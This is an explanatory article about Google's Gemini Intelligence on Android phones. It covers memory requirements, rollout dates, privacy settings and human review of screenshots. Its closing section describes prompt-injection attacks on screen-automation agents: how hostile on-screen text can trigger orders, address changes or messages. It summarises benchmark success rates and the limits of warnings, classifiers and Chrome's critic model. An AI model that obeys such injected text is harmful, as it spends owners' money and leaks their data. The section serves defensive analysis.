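*Google Prepares Pixel Buyers for Increased Prices, Less RAM* (Tim, 2026) cites Morgan Stanley data showing that the price of one gigabyte of memory rose from $2.80 in 2025 to $12 in 2026. At those prices, raising a phone from 8 GB to 12 GB cost about $11 in 2025 and $48 a year later. A manufacturer may absorb $48 in a $1,000 phone, but that is a lot for a $300 one. Shakil Barkat, a Google vice president, also said the company was working to make Android and its apps run better with less memory. That should help people with cheaper phones, but it won't make those phones eligible for Gemini Intelligence.

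### Why cloud features need a powerful phone

Screen automation and Rambler's rewriting both depend on Google's cloud, which makes the requirements harder to understand than if Gemini Intelligence ran on the phone. heise wrote that it does run on the phone, and counted this as an advantage for privacy. ChannelNews' *Google’s Gemini Intelligence May Be Limited To Elite Android Devices* said the memory requirement "strongly suggests" demanding models that rely heavily on the phone.

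Google has published the requirements but hasn't said which feature needs 12 GB, or why. Its only public explanation seems to be Brooks's statement that Gemini Intelligence "integrates premium hardware and innovative software". The proposed reasons are therefore guesses, some more plausible than others.

Local models are part of the answer. A model takes up memory while it runs, and the amount depends on how many parameters (adjustable numbers) it has and how many bits the phone uses to store each one:

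memory in gigabytes ≈ billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A hypothetical model with 4 billion parameters at 4 bits each needs about 2 GB of memory. That leaves 10 GB for everything else on a 12 GB phone, but only 6 GB on an 8 GB phone. The phone could load the model only when needed, but with a delay each time. This matters most for features like Magic Cue, which work in the background and do some of their processing on the phone.

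Screen automation also uses the phone's memory, even though the model that controls it doesn't run on the phone. The phone has to keep a shopping app, for example, running on the virtual display while the owner uses another app. When memory runs short, Android closes background apps, which could end the task halfway through. This is a plausible reason to require plenty of memory, but it doesn't explain why the minimum is 12 GB rather than 8 GB.

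The case that Rambler needs newer hardware is weak, since Pathak's unofficial copy of it worked on a Pixel 9a, one of the A-series phones with 8 GB of memory. Keverenge's August warning about newer hardware was based on Google's list of the first seven phones with Nano 4, the next version of the model: the four Pixel 11 phones and Samsung's three new foldables. But the foldables had Nano 4 without Rambler, and in November Google brought Rambler to the Pixel 10, which had been on the Nano v3 list. If Google had updated the Pixel 10 to a newer version of Nano by then, the version number was never a fixed limit of the hardware.

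Google also offers many AI features on less powerful phones. On 18 November it made the ordinary Gemini app, including spoken conversations and image creation, available on Android phones with less memory, according to Logan (2026) in *The Gemini app is now available on lower-memory Android devices*.

A second guess is that the requirements set a minimum quality standard for phones that carry the brand. This would explain the rules on media, crashes and updates, which have little to do with AI, and it fits Weinbach's view of Gemini Intelligence as a premium label. A slow phone that drops tasks would make Gemini look bad, even if the manufacturer were at fault.

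In *The Pixel 11 Pro is setting a dangerous precedent for Android upgrades*, Radochia (2026) suspects that AI features are kept exclusive to sell new phones, because phones now last for years and new cameras no longer tempt people to upgrade. He notes that Google first reserved Magic Cue for phones with the Tensor G5 chip, then brought it to phones that weren't supposed to get it. He adds that Google had considered the Pixel 8 short of memory for Gemini Nano, but the phone later got some AI functions through the cloud, though they were slower and less secure.

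Rambler followed a similar course. Google advertised it with the Pixel 11 in August and brought it to the Pixel 10 three months later, so anyone who replaced a Pixel 10 in August to get Rambler could have kept their old phone and waited. Google may have held the feature back to sell new phones, or it may have needed the time for testing.

These explanations can all be partly true. Running local models and a second app are good reasons to want more memory, and the brand explains most of the other rules. But none of these is a convincing reason to keep Rambler off an 8 GB phone with a good connection.

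### From six apps to more than 100

The screen automation beta was available for six apps on the Galaxy S26 by mid-March, but only to English speakers in the United States, according to SamMobile (2026). The Pixel 10 series got it that month in a regular software update, according to *Samsung Galaxy S26's best new AI feature is now available* (Tom's Guide). By June, Google's help page also listed Korea, but not for the Pixel 10.

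| Date in 2026 | Devices | What arrived | Countries | Compared with the May promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Galaxy Z Fold8 Ultra, Z Fold8, Z Flip8 | Screen automation in more than 40 apps, with pictures or the screen as part of the request | United States and Korea | On time for the latest Galaxy phones |
| August | Pixel 11 series | Rambler, Proactive Assistance, screen automation | Varies by feature; no Proactive Assistance in the UK | On time for the latest Pixel phones |
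| Summer, exact date unclear | Galaxy S26 series | Gemini Intelligence, with Android 17 following from 16 September | Android 17 in Korea first, then the US | Probably on time |
| October | Googlebook laptops | Create My Widget, among other features | Not clear | On time for "later this year" |
| 10 November | Pixel 10 series | Rambler, personal suggestions, wider screen automation | Automation in the US, UK, India and Japan | Late, if "latest Pixel" meant this phone |
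| From 10 November | Pixel phones | Create My Widget, over several weeks | Five countries, in English | After the summer |
| 19 November (pre-orders) | Motorola Signature 27 | Rambler and other features | Pre-orders in the US | No specific promise |

Google said in a footnote to its July announcement that the figure of 40 apps included apps from both the United States and Korea, so an owner in either country may have had fewer. Siddiqui's count of 114 in November also covers more than one country.

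Google technically kept its promise to start with the latest Galaxy and Pixel phones in the summer, because by August the latest models were Samsung's new foldables and the Pixel 11. But when Google made the promise in May, the latest Pixel was the Pixel 10. Droid Life (2026) reported that week that Google had named the Galaxy S26 and Pixel 10 series as the first phones to get the features in the summer.

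Google was late with the Pixel 10 by that report's timeline. On 27 August, Li wrote that it remained to be seen whether either series would officially get Gemini Intelligence. *Pixel 10 with Gemini Intelligence, custom widgets, and more* (Fajardo, 2026) announced it for the Pixel 10 on 10 November, about seven weeks after the end of summer and six months after the show. Pixel 10 owners had the beta in the meantime, but not the new Gemini Intelligence features.

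It is less clear when the Galaxy S26 got Gemini Intelligence. In November, Newsroom America's summary of Google's announcement listed it among the phones that got the features "this summer", which is hard to reconcile with Li's doubts at the end of August. Android 17 may explain the difference, since Google requires phones to pass its tests on that version. Mishra (2026) reported in *Five One UI 9 features you should try first* that Samsung released its Android 17 update, One UI 9, for the Galaxy S26 in Korea on 16 September, which is just within the summer. Schoon (2026) reported in *Samsung rolling out Android 17, One UI 9 for more Galaxy S26* that the update was still reaching more owners in the United States on 28 September. Google may also have counted the wider automation that some S26 owners already had.

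The features also differ between brands. In late August, Samsung's foldables had neither Rambler nor Create My Widget, and the November summary lists only Pixel and Motorola phones as getting Rambler. Gemini Intelligence on a Samsung phone may therefore be mainly screen automation.

By November, Keverenge listed the automations as available in India, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, though the Pixel 10 still didn't qualify in South Korea. The list includes no country in the European Union, which has ordered Google to open such functions to rival assistants. Williams (2026) reports in *Google expands AI features to more Android phones* that the November announcement didn't include any African countries either.

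Google also added Device Assistance, which it had not promised in May. It lets owners ask for help with the phone itself, for example to free up space, check which apps can use their location, or silence everything except important calls.

### Watches, cars, glasses and laptops

Google had promised other devices for later in the year, but by early December only laptops had clearly arrived, with the Googlebook in October.

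Create My Widget is the first Gemini Intelligence feature for watches. Google said on 10 November that the feature would reach the Pixel Watch within a few weeks. Since the summer, Samsung's Galaxy Watch 9 has let wearers talk to Gemini by raising a wrist, but Google did not present this as part of Gemini Intelligence.

Owners of Pixel phones with Gemini Intelligence will get proactive suggestions in Android Auto, which shows apps from the phone on the car's screen. The car probably doesn't need 12 GB of memory, because the phone does the processing. Google said only that the suggestions would arrive "soon", so it could still keep its promise with less than a month to go.

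Glasses have the least evidence of a release. In July, Google said the glasses it developed with Samsung would launch in the fall, with frames from Gentle Monster and Warby Parker. Neither Newsroom America nor Williams mentions glasses in their accounts of the November announcement.

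## What Google promises about data and control

Gemini Intelligence needs private information to be useful, such as the home address in a taxi app or a friend's messages. *Android's Agentic Future*, the security post that accompanied the May announcement, explained how Google would protect this information. According to Webster (2026), the post came from David Kleidermacher, Google's vice president for platform security and privacy. He based it on three principles: explicit user control, comprehensive data protection and operational transparency.

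Few companies would disagree with those principles, so their value depends on the settings and software that put them into practice. These controls are strongest for features that work in the background, like Magic Cue, and weaker for screen automation, which sends screenshots of other companies' apps to Google.

### Permission, confirmation and handover

The owner controls screen automation mainly by choosing "Always allow", "Ask every time" or "Do not allow" in Gemini's settings. Connected Apps have separate settings, so Gemini can still use those apps if the owner chooses "Do not allow".

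The same setting applies to every app that Gemini operates. This fits poorly with Kleidermacher's statement that Gemini can reach only the apps the owner allows. Owners who pick "Ask every time" decide before each task, in Android's consent dialog. With "Always allow", Google effectively decides for them through its list of permitted apps. Someone who is happy for Gemini to order coffee may not want it in their email, and Microsoft Outlook was on that list in November, although Gemini could not yet operate it. Kleidermacher promised that a setting to turn on automation for specific apps would arrive "later this year".

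Android has a stricter default for employers' data. According to Bayton, a website about managing company phones, Android 17 blocks automation inside work profiles, the separate part of a phone that holds an employer's apps. Administrators can also disable automation on the rest of a company-owned phone.

Google keeps the user involved in a running task through handovers and confirmations. In a handover, Gemini pauses and the user operates the app. Google's help page lists handovers for passwords, payment details, signing in, creating an account and finalizing a transaction. In a confirmation, the user approves a step, such as sending a message to a driver or changing a delivery address, and Gemini then carries it out.

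Users never have to give Gemini their passwords, because it can hand control to them when they need to sign in. Google tells people to enter sign-in and payment details directly in the app, not in the chat. But it doesn't say whether Gemini stops taking screenshots while the user has control. Apps usually hide passwords behind dots, but card numbers are often visible as they're typed, so a screenshot could capture them.

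Android Authority's *First the Galaxy S26 series, now Gemini task automation is rolling out* (2026) reported in March that the Pixel 10 had the "Take control" button. That makes it harder to explain why the help page said in November that it didn't.

Google words all these safeguards cautiously, saying that Gemini "may pause" for a handover and "aims to ask" for confirmation. It doesn't explain whether the stop before a purchase is a fixed rule in the software or a judgment by the model. A fixed rule could hold even when the model misreads the screen, but if the model has to recognize the purchase button, a misreading could defeat the safeguard. Google's warnings suggest that at least part of the protection depends on the model reading the screen correctly.

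### Who is responsible for a mistake

Kleidermacher wrote in a May post that Gemini "is designed to require user confirmation before making purchases". Google's help page warns that Gemini might complete a purchase without permission. These statements can both be true, since Gemini may not always work as designed, but the post alone gives a more reassuring impression.

The help page says something the post doesn't mention, that the owner is responsible for what goes wrong, "including mistakes and unexpected results like purchases". It also says that Google's safeguards don't guarantee protection against every risk, and advises against using the feature for tasks that involve sensitive information.

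Suppose Gemini orders the same dinner twice. The restaurant receives two valid orders from the phone owner's account, paid with her saved card, and has no way to tell that one was a mistake. She has to ask the restaurant or the delivery service for a refund, because the help page doesn't offer any remedy from Google. Consumer law in her country may give her additional rights.

Google has reasonable grounds for not promising to pay for the agent's mistakes. It can't easily tell whether an owner wanted two dinners, and such a promise would invite false claims. The owner also chose the task and can stop it. But Google's model chooses each tap, and only Google can improve the model. An owner who puts the phone away, as Google invites her to, isn't in a good position to prevent an error.

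Android Authority's *Gemini gets one step closer to controlling other apps* (2026) raised a similar objection in February, before the feature launched. A test version of the Google app that its reporter examined included an instruction to supervise Gemini "closely".

Google's best safeguard is that Gemini stops at checkout, which Android Authority called "a very sensible approach" in March. This protects users less when Gemini changes an address or messages a driver, because the harm may come before any checkout. That is presumably why Google wants a separate confirmation for those steps.

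The advice about sensitive information is harder to follow than it looks. Google's examples are sign-in and payment details, but the errands it built screen automation to do can also reveal a lot. A ride request may show that the owner is going to a clinic, and a grocery order may include a pregnancy test.

### Private Compute Core, protected KVM and Private AI Compute

Kleidermacher named three technologies that protect "ambient data", the information a phone picks up in the background, such as an incoming message, the music playing in a room, or whatever is on the screen.

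Private Compute Core is an isolated area of Android where AI features can work on such data. With Smart Reply, for example, a model inside it can use an incoming message to suggest an answer without exposing the message to other apps or the cloud. *Private Compute Core Architecture (2022)*, Google's technical description, explains that features inside the area can't contact outside servers directly and have to go through a separate component called Private Compute Services. That component's code is open source, so outside experts can check what it can send.

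Protected KVM, the pKVM in Google's phone requirements, guards against a more serious attack, in which someone takes over Android itself. The attacker may then get into a sealed-off area within Android, because that area relies on Android for its security. The attacker should still be unable to reach the memory of a pKVM virtual machine.

Both of these work on the phone. Private AI Compute extends the idea to Google's data centers, for tasks that need a larger model. *Google's Private AI Compute* describes an isolated space that runs on Google's own AI chips and uses "Titanium Intelligence Enclaves." An enclave is a part of a computer that the hardware closes off, so that even the people who run the machine shouldn't be able to read the data inside.

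Two years before Gemini Intelligence, Google (2024) described its goal by comparing this sort of sealed computing to "a virtual smartphone in the sky". The comparison is fair in terms of secrecy if the system works as described, but the phone's owner can't inspect the data center.

Kleidermacher responds to that problem by pointing to outside checks. He wrote that key parts of Google's AI security architecture are open source, audited by third-party experts, and "binary transparent". Binary transparency means a company publishes a permanent record of the software versions it releases, so outsiders can check that a device or server runs one of them and not a secretly altered copy. This is better than a bare promise, but his post doesn't say which parts these are.

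### What protects the screenshots

Gemini takes screenshots for screen automation during a task that the owner requested, so they aren't ambient data. Kleidermacher did not promise any of the three technologies for them. For many Gemini Intelligence features, he offered the more general protection of infrastructure that "already protects Google products used by billions of people everyday".

That is a serious level of security, and Google has a long record of defending email and photos against outsiders. But ordinary cloud security doesn't keep the data from Google, which Private AI Compute is supposed to do. The clearest evidence that the screenshots lack this protection is that Google's reviewers can look at them, which would be impossible if the screenshots stayed in a system closed even to Google.

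Google says Private AI Compute can run its most capable Gemini models, so it might be able to run screen automation there. It has not explained why it doesn't. One likely reason is that engineers learn from failed tasks, which they couldn't examine in a sealed system. Google also checks for misuse, which would be harder there, and cost may be another factor.

Without a sealed system, the owner depends on limits to what Gemini can capture in screenshots and on rules for handling them afterwards. Google designed Gemini to stay within the apps and actions relevant to the task, so booking a taxi shouldn't produce a screenshot of her bank balance. But Google warns that screenshots can include anything visible. In a taxi app, that may mean her name, home address and past trips, as well as the name and number plate of the driver, who hasn't agreed to this.

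Before Google stores a location with someone's Gemini activity, it reduces the precision to an area of more than three square kilometers with at least 1,000 users. Its privacy notice doesn't promise to blur addresses in screenshots, so a stored screenshot could still show someone's exact home address.

### Human review and the Keep activity setting

The Keep activity setting lets trained reviewers see automation screenshots and lets Google use the screenshots to improve its services. Reviewers see a subset of chats, so they presumably see only some of the screenshots. They judge whether Gemini's responses were poor, wrong or harmful, and suggest better ones.

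Keep activity is on by default for adults' personal accounts, according to *Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats* (anoni.net community, 2026). Screen automation is available only to those accounts, so everyone who can use it starts with review on unless they have already changed the setting.

Google disconnects chats from the owner's account before sending them to outside reviewers, but a picture in a chat, such as one of a delivery order, may still show the owner's name and address. Google deletes saved activity after 18 months by default, and the owner can delete it sooner. Google keeps chats that reviewers have already seen for up to three years, even if the owner deletes the saved activity.

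If an owner turns off the Keep activity setting, Google stops using her future chats to train its models, unless she sends feedback. Under the rules in force in October, Google still kept those chats for 72 hours. Turning the setting off also stops routine review for product improvement, which is most of what a typical owner would worry about, but people may still review chats to protect Google, its users or the public.

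The main objection to this arrangement has been what users lose by opting out. In June, TechRadar's *Gemini warned me humans might review my chats* described Google's on-screen warning about human review as unusually explicit and criticized the surprising downside of turning the setting off. Google's notice lists several drawbacks. Without Keep activity, Gemini can't use Google Workspace, which includes Gmail and Calendar, so it can't look up a flight in the owner's email. Phone, Messages and WhatsApp still work. Google doesn't list Keep activity among the requirements for screen automation, so the owner can apparently turn it off and still have Gemini fill a shopping cart.

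Another complaint is that paying doesn't help. A post on the forum Hacker News on 4 November started a discussion about Google training on paid subscribers' chats. The anoni.net community checked Google's help pages that week and found no distinction between free and paid plans, so even the most expensive plan starts with the same default as the free one.

Google usually answers privacy concerns by saying that it does not sell personal information or use Gemini chats to show ads, and that human review makes the service better and safer. It does not commit to keeping the ads policy, only to telling people clearly if it changes. Where UK or EU data protection law applies, Google justifies most product improvement by its "legitimate interests", so it doesn't ask for consent first, although people may have a right to object. This is now relevant to screen automation, which the Pixel 10 offers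 in the United Kingdom.

On 17 November, Google partly addressed the complaint about opting out. McNeal (2026), in *Google now lets Gemini users opt out of AI training*, reported that new settings would let people keep their chat history without letting Google train on it. The change was due to reach users worldwide over the following weeks.

It also makes privacy worse for people who turn history off, because Google will keep their chats for around two months instead of 72 hours. The people most likely to turn history off are those who want Google to keep as little as possible. Google's October notice ties the review of screenshots to the Keep activity setting, and it isn't yet clear how the new settings will control that review.

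Google makes a firmer promise about phone calls than about screenshots. On some Pixel phones, Gemini can call a restaurant or shop on the owner's behalf. Google stores transcripts of those calls on its servers but promises not to train its AI models on them. By default, it can train on screenshots, though a screenshot of a dinner order may reveal as much as a transcript of a dinner reservation.

### Live view, activity logs and missing controls

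Google has largely kept its promise of transparency while a task is running, through the live view and the progress notification. The owner can't dismiss the notification, so she should at least notice a task she started by accident.

It is harder to find out afterwards what Gemini did. Since Android 12, Android's Privacy Dashboard has shown people what data their apps have accessed. Kleidermacher promised it would "soon" also show which AI assistants had been active in the last 24 hours and which apps they had used. Android Authority's *Android will soon show what AI assistants are doing on your phone* noted that the dashboard would probably cover other companies' assistants too, but that Google had given no date.

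The log may be of limited use when it arrives. From Kleidermacher's description, it would show that Gemini had used Uber Eats but not necessarily what it ordered. It would also cover only the past 24 hours, so it would not help an owner who notices an unexpected charge two days later. Android already keeps its record of AppFunctions calls for seven days, so a longer log seems technically possible.

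The log was still missing on 31 August. In *Android 17 QPR2 Beta 4 puts AI agents under supervision*, Mehta and AssembleDebug (2026) found a new "Agents" page in a test version of Android's second quarterly update. The page was meant to list agents that can get information or take actions within apps, but it was empty on their phone.

*Android 17 QPR2 is here* (Bonggolto, 2026) reported the finished update on 10 November. A Japanese summary, *Google、Android 17 QPR2 を Pixel 向けに配信* (HelenTech, 2026), highlighted color choices, the status bar, audio broadcasts and protection against phone scams. Google released another set of Android features on 2 December, and *12月のAndroid Dropアップデート配信開始* (携帯総合研究所, 2026) led with photo sharing between nearby phones. Google could have added the log without much publicity, but there is no clear sign that it did.

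The August test version did contain a different log, for data leaving Private Compute Core. According to *Android Authority's New Android 17 QPR2 feature lets you peek inside (2026)*, the phone's owner can choose a limited record of up to three days or a detailed one of up to 12 hours, each capped at 100 MB, and can download or delete either. Android warns the owner before the detailed record is switched on, because it may contain sensitive information. The log could help experts check Google's claims about Proactive Assistance. It probably won't show the screenshots from screen automation, since Google doesn't say that they pass through Private Compute Core.

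| Control | What Google promised | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "Always allow", "Ask every time", "Do not allow" | Owner can change it at any time | Available by June |
| Live view and progress notification | Visible whenever Gemini automates an app | Available since March |
| Automation switch for each app | "Later this year" | No clear sign of release |
| 24-hour log of assistants | "Soon" | No clear sign of release |
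| Android Halo, an icon that shows when an agent is working in the background | "Later this year" | Not out by the end of August; no clear sign since |
| Separate settings for chat history and AI training | Within weeks of 17 November | Rollout announced |

Google's October notice also describes a choice between "Don't allow", "Allow once", "Allow for this chat" and "Always allow" for Gemini's actions. This is more flexible than the three older choices, but Google doesn't say there whether an owner can set it separately for each app. There is no way to exclude particular apps or see a record of what Gemini did in the others, the two controls that would help most after someone has chosen "Always allow".

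### What each feature sends, and how to stop it

Google has not published one list of what every Gemini Intelligence feature sends to its servers. The table combines Google's privacy notice and help pages with what is known about each feature, and "probably" marks details these sources don't confirm. Google's automated systems process the data in every row, so the third column lists only the people and companies that may see it.

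| Feature | What leaves the phone | Who may see it | How to turn it off or limit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen automation | The request and screenshots of the app | Trained reviewers, if Keep activity is on; the app's maker receives the order | Choose "Do not allow" under Screen automation in Gemini's settings |
| Connected Apps | Information from the chat, device and location details, content from linked apps | The linked service; reviewers may see saved chats | Disconnect the service under Connected Apps |
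| Form filling with Gemini | Probably details of the form and the information Gemini looks up | The website or app that receives the form; Google doesn't specify whether reviewers can | Disconnect Gemini from Autofill with Google |
| Rambler | Probably the voice recording and text in the field, except in offline mode | Google promises not to store the audio but is less clear about the text | Choose "Standard" in Gboard's voice typing settings |
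| Create My Widget | Probably the description and data from any Google apps the owner allows | Google doesn't specify | Refuse access to Google apps, or remove the widget |
| Gemini in Chrome, including auto browse | The address and content of the current tab and other shared tabs, including content the owner may not see | Reviewers may see saved activity; websites receive what auto browse enters | Stop sharing tabs; don't start auto browse tasks |
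| Magic Cue and Proactive Assistance | Some personal data, when the phone uses Private AI Compute | Only the owner, according to Google | Switch the feature off, or deselect apps in its settings |

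## Hostile text on the screen: the prompt injection risk

Phone owners can limit what Gemini sends to Google, but they can't control what strangers write in the apps it reads. A restaurant's page in a delivery app may include text from the restaurant, its customers and its advertisers. If one of them writes an instruction to the AI in place of a review, Gemini might follow it.

Prompt injection occurs when an AI system reads text or other content as data but obeys it as an instruction, against the user's interest. On its help page for screen automation, Google says such an instruction could, for example, make Gemini place an order without the phone owner's confirmation, change her delivery address, or send messages through an app's chat. She may not be able to see the instruction on her screen.

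### Why Gemini can't simply ignore it

An ordinary delivery app can display a review containing the words "cancel this order" without cancelling anything, because its code never treats reviews as commands. A language model has no such barrier. It receives the owner's request, Google's standing instructions and the screenshot as one input, and has to infer from the wording and context which parts to act on. Training makes it tend to favor the owner's request but doesn't guarantee that it will.

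Screenshots add to the problem. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *MIRAGE* that agents that work from screenshots can't reliably tell the app's own buttons and labels from text written by other users. The app records who wrote each piece of text, but the screenshot doesn't include that information.

Gemini also can't ignore all on-screen text that looks like an instruction. To order a coffee, it has to follow instructions such as "Choose a size to continue." If the owner asks for the best-reviewed pizza nearby, the reviews are supposed to influence the result.

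Guo and colleagues tested five models, most of them small, on 1,111 altered screenshots from ten popular apps, including Amazon, WhatsApp and TikTok. Each screenshot contained text meant to draw the model away from the user's goal. The models chose the attacker's action in 23.0% to 30.2% of cases. Attacks worked most often on Amazon, at an average of 43%. How realistic the text looked had almost no relation to whether it worked, so a filter for odd-looking text would miss many attacks.

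### How often hostile text misleads phone agents

Larger models are vulnerable too. *MobileWorldSafety* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on 142 tasks in 13 Android apps, including mail, calendar, maps and shopping. The user's request was always harmless, but the agent would normally come across a hostile instruction while carrying it out, for instance in an email or on a web page. A program then checked the phone for the intended harm, such as an email to the attacker, and an AI model judged the unclear cases. The researchers excluded tasks in which an agent failed before it reached the hostile text, since counting those would have made less capable agents look safe.

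The hostile text misled the agents, at least partly, in 40.4% to 66.9% of the remaining tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest rate and completed only 30.0% of the tasks safely. It was also the only agent with a notably high rate of financial harm. All six agents did best when the hostile text was in a structured response from a tool rather than in an app's content. That is a point in favor of Connected Apps, although the study didn't test them.

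*DIBench* (Hu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) studied a subtler harm that is more relevant to what Gemini does on phones today. The researchers asked agents to choose from a list, such as picking the cheapest or highest-rated product, and altered the screen to favor one option. They tested 36,672 altered cases, using screens from seven real apps, including Amazon, Walmart and Foodpanda, and three simulated ones. An attack counted as a success only if the agent chose the attacker's option on the altered screen but not on the clean one.

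The attacks' highest success rate was 52.2%, against an agent that used Qwen3-VL, a model anyone can download. Closed models resisted better. In the simulated apps, the highest rate was 19.5% against Gemini 3 Flash and 23.4% against OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Gemini 3 Flash's result may be partly because it often chose nothing. Even on screens without an attack, it chose an option only 39.5% of the time.

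The attacks could make an agent look more capable if screen automation is measured by how many tasks reach the final screen. One agent finished choosing in 42.0% of clean cases and 72.4% of altered ones, because the hostile text cut short its searching and comparing.

Even a low attack success rate may be falsely reassuring. *Mobile Probe* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built 83 test cases in 12 apps and first tried hostile messages adapted from earlier benchmarks. These misled Gemini 3.1 Pro in 6.8% of cases. When a program revised each message in response to the agent's actions, with up to 15 attempts per case, the rate rose to 85.1%. Two other agents had almost the same result. A real attacker can also try again, so the higher figure is the better guide to what a determined attacker could achieve.

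The owner might not notice an attack, either, because the groceries she asked for could still be in the cart. Jin and colleagues looked at successful attacks that aimed to steal or alter information, in tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro could normally complete. In 68.1% of them, the model also finished what the user had asked for.

The rates differ widely because the researchers used different texts, tasks and definitions of success. They agree that hostile text often works, but they don't provide one overall failure rate for phone agents.

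### Defenses and their costs

The simplest defense is to add a warning to the agent's standing instructions that it should not trust what it reads in apps. Chen and colleagues found that this reduced the attack rate for Gemini 3 Flash from 57.9% to 41.5%. But the number of tasks in which the agent resisted the attack and then failed to do its job rose from 5 to 19, so much of the improvement came in tasks the agent didn't complete. A shopper is better off with an agent that stalls than with one that follows an attacker's instructions, but she still has to do the shopping herself.

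Hu and colleagues tested a similar warning and two other defenses on screens from the real apps. Each had good and bad results, depending on the agent, the model and the hostile text:

| Defense | A good result | A bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Warning in the agent's instructions | Attack success fell from 44.6% to 5.3% | Attack success rose from 44.6% to 46.7% |
| Adding slight noise to the screenshot | Fell from 52.2% to 41.3% | Rose from 45.8% to 60.0% |
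| Second model that checks the screenshot for hostile text | Caught 99.7% of the most blatant texts | Caught 18.2% of the least conspicuous |

The checking model never raised a false alarm on a clean screen, so it would not interrupt normal use. But it can miss hostile text that an attacker has made inconspicuous.

Stronger designs keep the part of the system that makes decisions away from untrusted text, or test whether that text caused a decision, but both approaches add delay. *AttriGuard* (2026) measured this delay for agents that use software tools rather than phone screens. Without a defense, Gemini 2.5 Flash took about 11 seconds on an average task. The paper reports that its own method takes about three times as long as having no defense, and that the strictest designs take roughly ten to a hundred times as long. Johnson's dinner order already took Gemini nine minutes, so Google has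 little room to add slow checks.

### How far this applies to screen automation

None of these studies tested Gemini's screen automation. Hu and colleagues say their benchmark doesn't cover commercial or preinstalled assistants. Some of the models they and others tested belong to the Gemini 3 series, which Google said in February powered the phone feature. But Google adds its own instructions and checks to the product, and it may have changed the model since.

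Most research agents also have wider access to the phone than Computer Control gives. *Not an A11y* (Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues, 2026) tested two such agents, each with two models. Nearly all of the hostile texts tried to make the agent leave its task, open Android's settings and read the phone's build number, a harmless stand-in for private data. The attacks succeeded in 82.2% of trials with the most vulnerable pairing of agent and model and in 15.0% with the least vulnerable.

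Computer Control should block that step, because Gemini has to list the apps it will use before a session starts. But this works only if Gemini uses Android's strict mode, since the older mode would still let it open the settings. It isn't clear which mode Gemini uses.

Computer Control may also block some other routes of attack. The agents in that study relied mainly on the accessibility tree, a structured description of an app's screen that can include text people don't see. Gemini works from screenshots, so text that exists only in the tree might never reach it. Notifications presumably appear on the owner's real screen, not the virtual display.

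Google's list of permitted apps should also block some of these attacks. It covers only official versions of apps, and 39 of Jin and colleagues' 83 cases used fake dialog boxes inside unofficial, altered copies. The other 44 used ordinary text, such as emails and posts, in genuine apps. Gemini 3.1 Pro still had a rate of 81.8% on these, so excluding altered apps would not have protected it much.

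A bigger reason for caution is that the researchers deliberately put hostile text in the agent's way. On a real phone, the harm depends on four numbers:

harmful tasks = all tasks × share that meet hostile text × share in which it works × share that the safeguards miss

Suppose people give Gemini a million tasks a day, one in 10,000 encounters hostile text, the text works half the time, and the safeguards miss one attack in ten. That makes five harmful tasks a day. These figures are illustrative, and the benchmarks measure only how often the text works. The share of tasks that encounter hostile text is probably tiny today, but it could rise quickly if attackers found these attacks profitable.

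Food and ride apps contain less text from strangers than an inbox does, but they do contain listings, and sellers have a constant commercial incentive to influence which product Gemini picks. Google's ban on misleading descriptions in Connected Apps suggests that it expects some developers to try. Steering purchases may therefore become a more common problem than theft, and sellers can attempt it without breaking into anything.

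### What Google's limits would stop

Google relies mainly on three limits that cover different harms: restricting which apps Gemini can use, asking for confirmation before sensitive steps, and leaving payment to the owner.

| What hostile text might attempt | Restricted apps | Confirmation | Payment by the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a banking app or the settings | Should stop it | Little effect | No effect |
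| Changing the delivery address | No effect | Should stop it, if Gemini asks | Gives her a last chance to notice |
| Sending a message to the driver | No effect | Should stop it, if Gemini asks | No effect |
| Placing an order | No effect | Should stop it, if Gemini asks | Should stop it, if Gemini recognizes the last step |
| Choosing a worse or more expensive product | No effect | Little effect | Gives her a last chance to notice |

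The "if" in several of these cells matters because Google hasn't clarified whether the model itself decides when to ask for confirmation. If it does, the same hostile text that proposes a new address could also cause it not to ask. Google lists an order placed without confirmation among the possible results of prompt injection, so it evidently doesn't consider that safeguard unbreakable.

Confirmation also depends on the owner reading the question. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) warns that people who see many requests stop reading them, which it calls approval fatigue, and that they tend to grant more access than necessary. An owner who approves five sensible requests from Gemini may approve the sixth without reading it. The question needs to be specific enough for her to check, such as "Deliver to 14 Mill Road?" rather than "Continue?"

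Leaving payment to the owner protects her money better than anything else on the list, but it only protects the current order. If Gemini changes the saved address in her account and she abandons the cart, the wrong address may still be there when she orders without Gemini the following week.

Harm is hardest to catch when hostile text influences what Gemini chooses. Gemini's choice of brand varied in Gizmodo's grocery test even without an attack, so an owner who is used to this has no reason to suspect one when Gemini picks a more expensive pasta. Naming the brand avoids some of the risk because it leaves less for hostile text to influence.

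Limiting which apps Gemini can use will probably protect people less as Google lets it do more. Computer Control already allows up to six apps in one session, and Microsoft Outlook is on Google's list. Jin and colleagues found that their attacks worked on Gemini 3.1 Pro in 77.8% of single-app tasks and 90.8% of multi-app tasks. An agent that works across apps reads more text from strangers and can send what it finds to more places.

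### What Google is borrowing from Chrome

In May, about two months after screen automation reached people's phones, Google wrote that it was "building new safeguards into Android" against prompt injection, similar to those in Chrome's auto browse. Google doesn't appear to have published a technical account of the Android safeguards, but it has published one for Chrome. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) calls the model that plans each step "inherently vulnerable" to prompt injection because it has to read untrusted web pages. Google trains that model on known attacks and steers it to prefer the user's instructions over the page's text, but designed the rest of the system on the assumption that these measures will sometimes fail.

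While the planning model reads a page, a classifier checks it for hostile instructions and can block actions based on them. Parker concedes that the classifier can't catch everything. When the planning model proposes an action, a separate model called the User Alignment Critic compares it with the user's goal and can veto it. The critic receives a short description of the action but not the page, so hostile text on the page can't reach it directly. After a veto, the planning model has to try something else, and after repeated failures Chrome can return control to the user.

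Chrome also restricts which websites the agent can use during a task. The full design has one list of sites that the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. If an advertisement comes from a site on neither list, its content never reaches the model. As of December 2025, Google had built only a simpler version, which tracked the sites where the agent could both read and act.

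Finally, Chrome asks the user for confirmation before the agent visits a site on a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks. For purchases and messages, Parker promises only that the agent "will try to pause".

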